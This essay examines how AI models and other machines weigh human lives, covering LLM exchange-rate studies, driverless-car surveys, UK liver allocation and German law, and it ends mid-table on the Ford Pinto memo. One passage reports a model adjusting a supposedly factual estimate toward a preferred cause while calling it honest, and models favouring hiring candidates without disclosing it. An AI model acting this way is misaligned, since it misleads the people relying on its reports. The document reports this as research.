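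Mantas Mazeika replied that his team had meant the model to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. He argued that spelling out the deaths describes different states of the world, so the utilities could reasonably change. He also thought the malaria example didn't apply, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. But he agreed that the models had no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the one-letter answers to snap judgements and the reasoned answers to considered ones. The team planned to add those results to the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't contain them.

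This reply removes most of what made the original figure alarming. A program that had to choose between patients would presumably have information about both of them and time to reason, so its snap judgement is less relevant than its reasoned answer. The remaining gap still matters, because a hospital could not defend a program that valued an American patient at 0.60 of a Japanese one. The researcher who did the rerun wasn't sure that the smaller gaps were distinguishable from noise, and one rerun of one model isn't enough to tell.

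The name used for a group can affect the answer as much as the rest of the question does. When another writer asked a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the original kind of question, "undocumented immigrants" ranked as the most valuable of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. The two phrases describe the same people, so a utility function over lives would have to give them the same value. The model seems to have been responding at least partly to the tone of the words.

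### The same choice in a news article and a school essay

People seldom ask a chatbot such questions in isolation. A value judgement is more likely to come up during another task, such as drafting an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects which options models choose. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, the same pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a neutral version with no task. Each model could reason briefly before it chose. The team collected more than 1.2 million choices. About half were between countries, on traits such as culture and life expectancy, and the rest were between 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika's team had used.

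The models ranked the 50 outcomes in much the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. They ranked nuclear war near the bottom whatever they were writing. But about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and outcomes about human life were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it wrote the school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

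Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, then divided one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For pairs that compared an outcome about human life with a gain of $1 million or $100 million, the median ratio was 1.89, so the money value of a life can nearly double between one writing task and another. This value also differs from the value of a statistical life, because nobody is paying to reduce their own risk.

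A ratio of utilities is unstable when the denominator is close to zero, because a tiny change in the denominator can then change the ratio a lot. For example, 2 divided by 0.1 is 20, but 2 divided by 0.2 is 10. This probably explains some of the largest shifts, which exceeded a factor of 22 for a tenth of the pairs. The median is less affected. These ratios are also different quantities from the numbers of lives that Mazeika's team calculated, so multiplying or dividing the ten-to-one figure by 2.47 would not be valid.

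Mazeika's team had found that the utilities barely changed when they varied the wording, spelling or language of the questions, or placed them within long stretches of computer code. But the code had nothing to do with the choice, whereas an essay or an article gives the model a reader to write for. Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of paraphrasing the question and changing the task on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, using the choices between countries. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10 percent of their comparisons, and changing the task did so in 37 percent. The neutral version, which leaves out the task, was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after Reddit, so it doesn't show the model's average behaviour in real use.

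None of the five contexts was medical, legal or military, so the study doesn't show which exchange rate to expect in a hospital. It does give hospitals a reason not to rely on a rate measured elsewhere.

Models can even rank countries in the opposite order when the question is about money. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country and the sum, from $1 to $25, and recorded the sum at which the answer changed from no to yes. On average, it changed at $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. For two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income explained more than 80 percent of the differences.

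He and colleagues asked only about time and did not test GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show that the same model ranks Africans' lives high and their time low. Local wages are also a defensible guide to what an hour is worth, though not to how bad an injury is.

### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A model's ranking of lives is dangerous mainly if the model acts on it. To show that it does, a researcher would need to give the model a realistic task, without asking what it prefers, and vary only who stands to gain or lose. The model's behavior would then have to shift in the direction its ranking predicts.

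Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. Across all the questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over from one-letter answers to free replies. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model can easily recognise that.

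Other researchers have compared the values models endorse with the choices they make. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that infers a model's stated values from abstract comparisons and its revealed values from 3,000 moral dilemmas with some context. Some versions also let the model answer "equal preference" or "depends", although the rankings exclude those answers. The original experiment did not offer "depends", which would be a sensible answer to many questions about whose life to save. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questionnaires with their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than their moves in the games implied.

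Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first measured how seven models ranked outcomes involving religions, nationalities, animals and policies, much as Mazeika's team had. Each model then entered a writing competition with an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third of the model's own ranking, such as saving many people of a nationality it favoured, or the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the pieces written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without seeing which outcome each would fund.

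The judges preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake. They were capable of better writing, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and of performing well. Letting the models reason before they wrote an essay did not change the main finding.

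Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. This is right about effort, but their test leaves two gaps. First, they found that models wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes can sometimes affect the work. Second, a machine that allocates ambulances can do damage through its choices, even if it tries no harder for one person than for another. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a 2026 study by Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A triage program's output would be more like advice than like an essay.

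Their seven models also didn't include the strongest of 2026. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested several more capable ones and found that values can affect answers that are supposed to be factual. In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and says that, because of a bet, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain number and to a bad one otherwise. In other runs the causes are swapped. This doesn't change the correct answer, but most models gave different estimates. In one run, where the good cause needed a figure of no more than 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

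Any program that compares risks depends on estimates. A hospital could give every patient the same weight, but if a language model estimated each patient's chance of survival, a preference for some patients could still skew those estimates. An inspector who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong. Betley and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they describe many of their effects as small and none of their tasks as high-stakes.

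Betley and colleagues have some evidence about how models act. In an exploratory experiment, models acting as agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues also cite realistic hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, in which models favoured female and Black candidates and didn't mention this in their reasoning. The hiring tests are the most relevant evidence, because the model makes a decision about people in a setting where such decisions really occur. But they concern jobs rather than lives, and neither result shows that a model would apply GPT-4o's exchange rates to patients.

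The evidence so far suggests that preferences can tilt a model's choices and estimates, but that the ranking does not make it try harder, as a desire would make a person do. An inspector could test a triage program by running it on thousands of invented patients, changing only the nationality or religion in each record, and comparing the recommendations and predicted survival rates. This would be more informative than asking the underlying model how many lives it would trade.

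### Retraining a model on simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones. Their method was inspired by citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen group of people studies a contested question, discusses it and makes recommendations. They simulated an assembly by prompting another language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with an age, sex, ethnicity, job, income, marital status and home state. They assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. The model then voted on the two outcomes as each of the six people. If four of the six chose A, the target for that question was a two-thirds probability of answering A. The team trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match these targets by minimising

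$$L = -p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where *p* is the share of the six votes for A, and *P(A)* and *P(B)* are the probabilities that the small model gives to each answer. *L* is lowest when *P(A)* equals *p*. A second term penalised changes to the model's internal workings on ordinary text, so that it would keep its other abilities.

After training on 10,196 questions, the small model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of 2,550 new questions, up from 73.2 percent. Its political preferences also moved away from the tight, left-leaning cluster where the team had found most models. These results show that training can change the answers, but the test was fairly easy. All the questions came from the same 373 outcomes, so each outcome had almost certainly appeared in training and only the pairings were new. The team reports no exchange rates between lives for the retrained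 model, although unequal rates were one of the reasons for retraining it.

Six votes are also very few. If 60 percent of the public prefers A, a random group of six will have a majority for A only about 54 percent of the time, a tie about 28 percent of the time, and a majority for B about 18 percent of the time. The team drew new profiles for every question, which evens out some of the noise over thousands of questions but also means that no fixed group held a consistent set of views.

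Using more profiles would fix the arithmetic but not the other problems. The simulated citizens never discussed anything, whereas members of a real assembly hear evidence, argue and sometimes change their minds. The researchers instructed them to stay true to their profile's biases, and told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which partly decided what each side thought. Every vote also came from the type of language model whose values the team wanted to correct. If Llama 3.3 misrepresents what a retired nurse in Ohio thinks about foreign lives, the training passes on the error, and no real nurse took part who could object. Mazeika and colleagues call the assembly a proof of concept and note that it uses models as stand-ins for people.

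The best argument for simulated citizens is that language models can be surprisingly good at predicting what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, length of life and much else. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person more often, about two thirds of the time. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 percent of the pairs. It can't have copied the survey's results, because nobody had published them yet.

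That is impressive, but the question was which life people would like to lead, not whose life a machine should save. Someone can know exactly what they want for themselves without having a settled view on which of two strangers should be saved. Abdel Haq and colleagues present the model's answers as a complement to human surveys, not a replacement. They could judge its accuracy only because they had also collected 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

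## Who sets the weights: surveys and transplant lists

The makers of a machine can ask the public to set its weights rather than do so themselves. Researchers on driverless cars have tried this with online games and surveys. The UK's liver transplant service instead ranks patients with a formula that statisticians fitted to the records of earlier patients.

### Forty million choices

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere put a game called the Moral Machine online. Players saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The game went viral, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

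Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20 that included babies, doctors, criminals, homeless people and pets. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session tested six contrasts, twice each: people against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high social status against low. The program also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

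For each feature, the team calculated how much more often players spared the characters who had it. For age, this is

$$\Delta = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

and it came to 0.49. One group always died, so the young survived in about three of every four such choices. Only the preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. Players also favoured people who crossed legally and, less strongly, people of high status, the fit and women. They had only slight preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

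A programmer could not use these numbers as weights in a formula, because they measure how often a feature decided the choice, not how much players valued it. Suppose every player valued a child's life 1 percent more than an old person's. They would all spare the child in an otherwise even choice, and Δ would be 1. If half the players valued the child's life a hundred times as much and the other half tossed a coin, Δ would be only 0.5.

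The answers also varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where players also cared more about sparing women and the fit. Players in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. A carmaker that followed these results would have to program the same car to give an old man's life a different weight in Japan than in France.

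The players were whoever visited the site. Each of the 130 countries had between 101 and 448,125 players, so a worldwide average mostly reflects the places where the game was popular. Hölzer notes that no African cluster emerged because few people in Africa took part. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, and hope that governments will hold their own public consultations.

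### Letting people refuse to choose

Players who thought a car should ignore sex could not say so directly. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, therefore asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, and gave about half of them the option of treating both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent would save women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. According to Hölzer, support for saving people of high status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 percent.

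In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the third option had an advantage because it was the only one without the word "kill". It could also have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second survey, which worded the option as the car deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell on several questions but was still 92.6 percent for gender and 84.7 percent for status. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who crossed legally.

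The Moral Machine team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who set a slider for each preference after the game. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and it was the most common setting for gender, fitness and status. But players still clearly favoured the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. Each slider started at the game's estimate of that player's preference, which may have pulled the answers towards the original results.

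The evidence that people don't want cars to consider sex or status therefore looks solid. For age, the result depends on the method. About 80 percent of people in Bigman and Gray's first survey wanted a car to treat children and the elderly equally, but answers on the sliders leaned towards the children.

### The car people praise and the car they would buy

Three members of the Moral Machine team had already found a different problem with asking people what cars should do. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys in the United States, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76 percent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

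The participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 when the passengers were themselves and a family member, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral, and they were happy for other people to have such cars.

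Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer does better with a car that protects its own passengers. Governments often solve such dilemmas by making the rule compulsory, as some do with vaccination for schoolchildren. Most participants opposed a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

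A compulsory rule could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose driverless cars that protect their passengers would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and cars that minimise deaths would prevent 1,010. If the law delayed all driverless cars by one year, saving ten more lives a year would take a century to make up for the 1,000 deaths. But the survey can't show that the delay would happen. The participants had never been offered a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap reflects the mood at the start of a new public issue and may not last.

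### Sharing a small risk

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, two researchers in Germany, replaced the certain deaths with small risks. Participants saw a driverless car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. The closer the car drove to one road user, the more likely it was to hit that one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a collision was very small, and lowest when the car drove exactly in the middle.

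A person who wanted only to avoid crashes would leave the car in the middle. One who wanted to minimise deaths would move it towards the vehicle with fewer people inside. Suppose there are five people in the car on the left and one in the car on the right, and the yellow car is empty. If it moves a distance *x* to the right of the middle, the expected number of deaths could be

$$D(x) = p\left(5e^{-kx} + e^{kx}\right)$$

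where *p* is the chance of hitting either car from the middle and *k* sets how quickly the chances change. Deaths are lowest where $e^{kx}$ equals the square root of 5. At that point the yellow car crashes about 34 percent more often than in the middle, but kills about a quarter fewer people on average.

On average, participants always kept the car closer to the one with fewer people, although the fitted trend was gentle. Going from equal numbers to five against one shifted the empty car by about nine of the 99 steps. When participants imagined riding in it, the shift was about eight, so they accepted a somewhat higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. Most of them seem to have known this, since 50 out of 57 people in a follow-up correctly picked the middle as the safest position for the passenger.

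The sample was less representative than it first appears, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who began the survey answered both control questions correctly, and the others never positioned a car. But Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found very similar preferences among almost 11,000 participants in eight countries with different cultures. The vast majority in every country weighed both the probability and the severity of an accident. Participants in no country gave cyclists more of an advantage than their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl also report that the social dilemma disappeared everywhere, and conclude that countries could agree more easily on how to share everyday risk than on whom to save in a crash.

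### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Experiments described in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) cast doubt on the obvious explanation, that people judge risks differently from certain deaths. In the classic trolley case, 92 percent of participants would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1 percent chance of escaping, 91 percent still would. When the five had an 80 percent chance of escaping, the figure fell to 49 percent. This nearly even split is consistent with the lowest-total rule, which favors neither option in that case because five people at a 0.2 risk of death and one person certain to die both amount to one expected death.

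Krügel then asked people about a driverless car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The single worker's risk was 1 percent, and the risk to the five ranged from 1 percent down to 0.2 percent. The answers were virtually the same as with the trolley, although an accident was now very unlikely. Adding risk to a forced choice therefore changes people's answers gradually and fairly predictably.

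The answer format probably matters more. In a forced choice where both sides faced a 1 percent risk, 90 percent of participants put the single road worker in danger. A carmaker that followed the majority would always steer towards the single person's side. But when people can choose from 99 positions on a slider, they move the car a little towards the smaller group and leave some of the risk with the larger one. The slider shows at least some of the difference between a strong preference and a slight one, which a forced choice can't.

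The sacrifice is also much smaller. In the example with five people on the left and one on the right, a passenger in the yellow car who counted her own life equally with the others would accept a risk about 15 percent higher than in the middle, for example 1.15 in a million instead of one in a million. Bonnefon's participants had to imagine that they, and in some versions a family member, would certainly die. Someone can refuse certain death and still gladly accept a slightly higher risk to give a full minibus more room.

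The questions differed too, which weakens the claim that the dilemma disappears. The German survey asked where the car should drive. Bonnefon's participants also approved on average of the sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car, and became reluctant only when asked whether they would buy such a car. To show that the dilemma is gone, researchers would have to offer people a choice between two cars, one of which takes slightly more risk for the sake of others.

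### From what people prefer to what a machine should do

Even a perfect survey would only describe opinion. Awad and colleagues argue that opinion matters in practice because citizens who reject the ethics of driverless cars won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, however good the philosophers' reasons are. This gives carmakers a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but it doesn't show that the public is right.

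Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair make a stronger case in the book that Hölzer reviews. They argue that neither philosophers nor majorities can settle the matter alone, and adapt the method in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021). Under it, a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. The preferences are first "laundered" by discarding those that come from bias or a badly designed study. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

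Age shows how the method works. The Moral Machine's players favoured the young, but Hölzer reports that 61.1 percent of people in Bigman and Gray's research preferred to treat all ages equally. The theories also disagree, since Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features while utilitarianism favours people with more years ahead of them. Human rights law bans age discrimination in most jurisdictions, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age.

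Paulo and Kirchmair are more confident about the number of people saved. They report that when Bigman and Gray's participants could choose equal treatment, 81.6 percent still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9 percent chose equality. Hölzer suspects that they swapped the two figures. But the Moral Machine team, replying to Bigman and Gray, described the number of people as the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer, which fits Paulo and Kirchmair's reading better.

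Hölzer's other objections are more serious. The method doesn't specify how much public support makes up for a poor fit with moral theory, so the method itself needs a weight. Considering human rights may also add little, because the method already counts the moral theories that forbid discrimination. And cars can't reliably detect people's age, sex or status, or always tell how many people are in a group, so engineers can't rely on preferences that depend on these details.

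Krügel reviews other critics who doubt that such preferences should count at all. Some object that a survey collects choices without the arguments for them, others that people may change their minds once they have lived with driverless cars. A majority may also be prejudiced. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine forced players to choose between black and white people. The totals might well show a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that cars should be programmed with it.

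Krügel replies that the people who use the roads should have a say in which risks are acceptable. That seems right, and the surveys at least questioned real people, unlike the simulated assembly that Mazeika's team used to retrain a language model. But people can have a say without having their first answers turned into code. If most voters are under 60, a vote to steer danger towards people over 60 is mostly a decision to put others at risk. Laundering is supposed to filter out such preferences, but whoever decides which ones to discard has already made much of the moral judgement that the survey was meant to provide.

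### Ranking patients for a liver

Hospitals have to decide who gets each donated liver while this argument continues. Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its patients by need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the national scheme that replaced this system and ranks most patients by how much they stand to gain from a transplant.

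NHS Blood and Transplant, or NHSBT, calls the measure the Transplant Benefit Score:

$$\text{TBS} = M_2 - M_1$$

*M<sub>2</sub>* is the patient's predicted five-year survival after a transplant from this donor, and *M<sub>1</sub>* is her predicted five-year survival if she stays on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, the program calculates the score for every patient on the scheme whose blood group and weight are compatible, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. The same patient can therefore rank differently for two livers.

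To build the two predictions, Allen and colleagues fitted statistical models to the UK transplant registry. They then took patients whom the models had not seen and simulated who would have received livers under three rules: ranking by *M<sub>1</sub>* alone, by *M<sub>2</sub>* alone and by the difference. An invented example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose survival means the number of years a patient can expect to live out of the next five:

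| Patient | Without transplant | With transplant | Five-year gain | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, 52 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Eli, 64 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Faye, 28 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 29 |

Ranking by need gives the liver to Dora, who will die soonest without it. Ranking by survival after the operation gives it to Faye. The benefit score gives it to Eli, because his five-year gain is the largest.

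Faye scores low because the formula covers only five years. She would probably survive four of them without a transplant, so a new liver adds little to her score. Nearly all of her gain would come after that. With a lifetime horizon, she would rank first by a wide margin.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that livers shifted from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. They describe the score's aim as maximising the years of life gained from transplants, so its five-year limit seems odd. That limit could explain at least part of the shift, because it leaves out the years in which young patients gain most.

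But Attia and colleagues also report that death rates evened out across the age range and that fewer patients died in the short term while waiting. This may look like an improvement to anyone who thinks a 64-year-old has as strong a claim to live as a 28-year-old. A short window also has a statistical advantage, because a model can predict the next five years more reliably than the next thirty. The length of the window works as a weight on age, even though it looks like a technical setting. Lengthening it shifts priority from patients in danger now to the young. The registry can supply survival predictions for either choice but can't show which is fairer.

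Settings that few patients would think to ask about, such as the baseline year, can matter too. The models predict each patient's survival relative to a baseline patient. An NHSBT paper on re-estimating the score gives the original baselines as a 51-year-old man with liver disease who joined the list in 2006 and, for cancer patients, a 57-year-old man who joined in 2009. It also shows how changing the baseline year could change the scores of people on the waiting list. Cancer patients and others compete for many of the same livers, so an adjustment that raises only one group's scores can move that group ahead of the other.

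Doctors have complained that the score is hard to follow. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis for such decisions. Ian Rowe, a Leeds liver specialist who signed the letter, is also named alongside NHSBT's statisticians in its paper on updating the score, so at least one critic has direct access to the people who maintain the formula.

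The public could help with the part that registry data can't settle. A survey might describe Eli and Faye, explain what each would gain over five years and over a lifetime, and ask who should get the next liver. Critics of the Moral Machine have shown that such a survey would also need an option to give both patients an equal chance and a way for people to say how strongly they favour one over the other.

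## What the law allows and how juries react to written trade-offs

A carmaker could not program a driverless car for German roads to protect the young first, even if a survey found that most people wanted this. In 2021 the German parliament added section 1e, on driverless cars, to the Road Traffic Act. Such a car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it can only choose which people to endanger, the official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), allows "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics).

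### Twenty rules for driverless cars

The clause goes back to a commission that Germany's transport minister set up in 2016. A former constitutional judge led its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) contains 20 rules. Rule 7 requires programmers to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Andrew Moore asked how many animals one human life is worth, and under this rule no number would be enough. The commission saw that the rule could go wrong with property, for example if a car caused an oil spill by hitting a road tanker, but adopted it because engineers could implement it and it promised to reduce accidents in most cases.

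Rule 9 bars any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. But it also says that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", and that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

According to rule 8, a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised in advance. A German driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame after looking at the circumstances, which a programmer has to decide without knowing. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* objected that such rules give engineers hardly any concrete instructions. The objection is fair, because a car without instructions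 for a dilemma will still do something.

### Passengers who would die anyway

The commission's ban on offsetting victims follows the reasoning in a case about hijacked planes. Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use as a weapon against people on the ground. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, declared that provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew cannot escape, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects and denies the value that every human being has.

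Some defenders of the provision argued that the people on board were doomed anyway. This argument would be decisive in a program that compared only outcomes, because shooting down the plane would kill nobody who would otherwise survive. The judges replied that the constitution protects a life no matter how little of it remains, and that officials on the ground could rarely be certain that nobody on the plane would survive. They called the idea that passengers consent to this risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction".

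The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, who could give up at any time and were responsible for the danger. They still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. They also left open whether someone who shot down a full plane without legal authority would be guilty of a crime. The ruling is relevant to cars because it limits what the state may authorise in advance, and a licensed driving program is also a decision made in advance.

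### Whether a car may count people

The commission thought that programming a car to reduce the number of victims could be different, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest when nobody can tell in advance who they will be. The argument works only if the program reduces the risk to every road user equally.

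Suppose a rule that minimises casualties cuts everyone's yearly risk of death from 5 in a million to 4. Each person has a reason to accept it, including those who later die because of it. Now suppose the rule instead cuts the risk to people in cars from 5 to 3 but raises the risk to an equal number of cyclists from 5 to 6. Expected deaths still fall overall, but the cyclists have no reason to accept it. A rule that minimises casualties may well have this effect, since it favours people who travel together over someone cycling alone.

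Whether everyone gains also depends on which planner the ethical one is compared with. In the Munich simulations, the ethical planner reduced harm to every group compared with the standard planner, but increased harm to people in vehicles compared with the selfish one.

Despite this argument, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. A car heading for two groups of pedestrians might be such a case. Steering away from a child into a cyclist who was safe in her own lane looks more like the sacrifice the commission rejected.

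In August 2017 the German federal government promised to make two of the principles binding, that people come before property and that nobody may rank people by personal characteristics, but it promised only to study the dilemmas further. The 2021 law follows the same pattern and doesn't mention the number of people. In the explanatory notes published by the German parliament, the government argued that any list of specific dilemmas would have gaps, so a general rule was more suitable. The wording of section 1e seems to let a car choose a crash that endangers one person over one that endangers five, since group size is not a personal characteristic. But the law must also satisfy the constitution, and the 2006 ruling makes it doubtful that a car may turn towards someone who was not in danger.

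The ban on personal features creates a problem because some of those features affect how badly a crash would hurt someone. Suppose the same impact would kill a 30-year-old 10 percent of the time and an 80-year-old 40 percent of the time. A car that used these figures would protect the older person, even while valuing both lives equally. The law forbids "weighting", which might leave room for such a prediction, but the commission's rule bars "any distinction" by age. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving age out of their harm score, so their planner underestimates the danger to frail people.

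### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) also forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics or ranking the lives of people outside a car below those of its occupants. In October 2016 a Mercedes executive, Christoph von Hugo, seemed to promise the opposite, as Casey (2017) recounts in *Amoral Machines*. He told a car magazine that if a car could be sure of preventing only one death, it should prevent that one first. Reporters took this to mean that Mercedes would save its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Within days the company said that the magazine had misquoted him and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users.

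The EU rules also suggest a maximum acceptable risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify a different measure. If each car in a fleet the size of Waymo's (3,067 vehicles) drove ten hours a day, that would allow about one death every eleven months. The measure counts all deaths together, so it would stay the same if a software change killed one more cyclist and one fewer passenger. The clause about people outside the car limits such an exchange. Another clause may also limit it, because it says that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

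Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles. The aim is for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to become safer overall. The Act itself doesn't rank people or say how a car should choose between them. A fleet could therefore meet the aim of safer roads overall while making cycling more dangerous, unless the statement of principles prevents it.

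On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a system for managing safety and present a documented argument that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes similar duties in a parallel UN text, including tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the cars are on sale. These duties cover how a company demonstrates safety, but they don't specify how much weight to give the cyclist or the child. A company could carry out every test without explaining how its cars choose between them.

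In the United States, NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles asked manufacturers to describe how their cars would handle ethical conflicts, but the 2017 guidance that replaced it did not. Federal safety standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. American authorities are therefore more likely to examine a trade-off after a crash, in an investigation or in court.

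### What the Pinto memo calculated

The best-known American example of a written trade-off is the 1973 Ford Pinto memo. In it, two Ford employees compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollover crashes with the value of avoiding the resulting deaths, burns and burnt vehicles.

| Loss avoided | Number | Value of each | Total |
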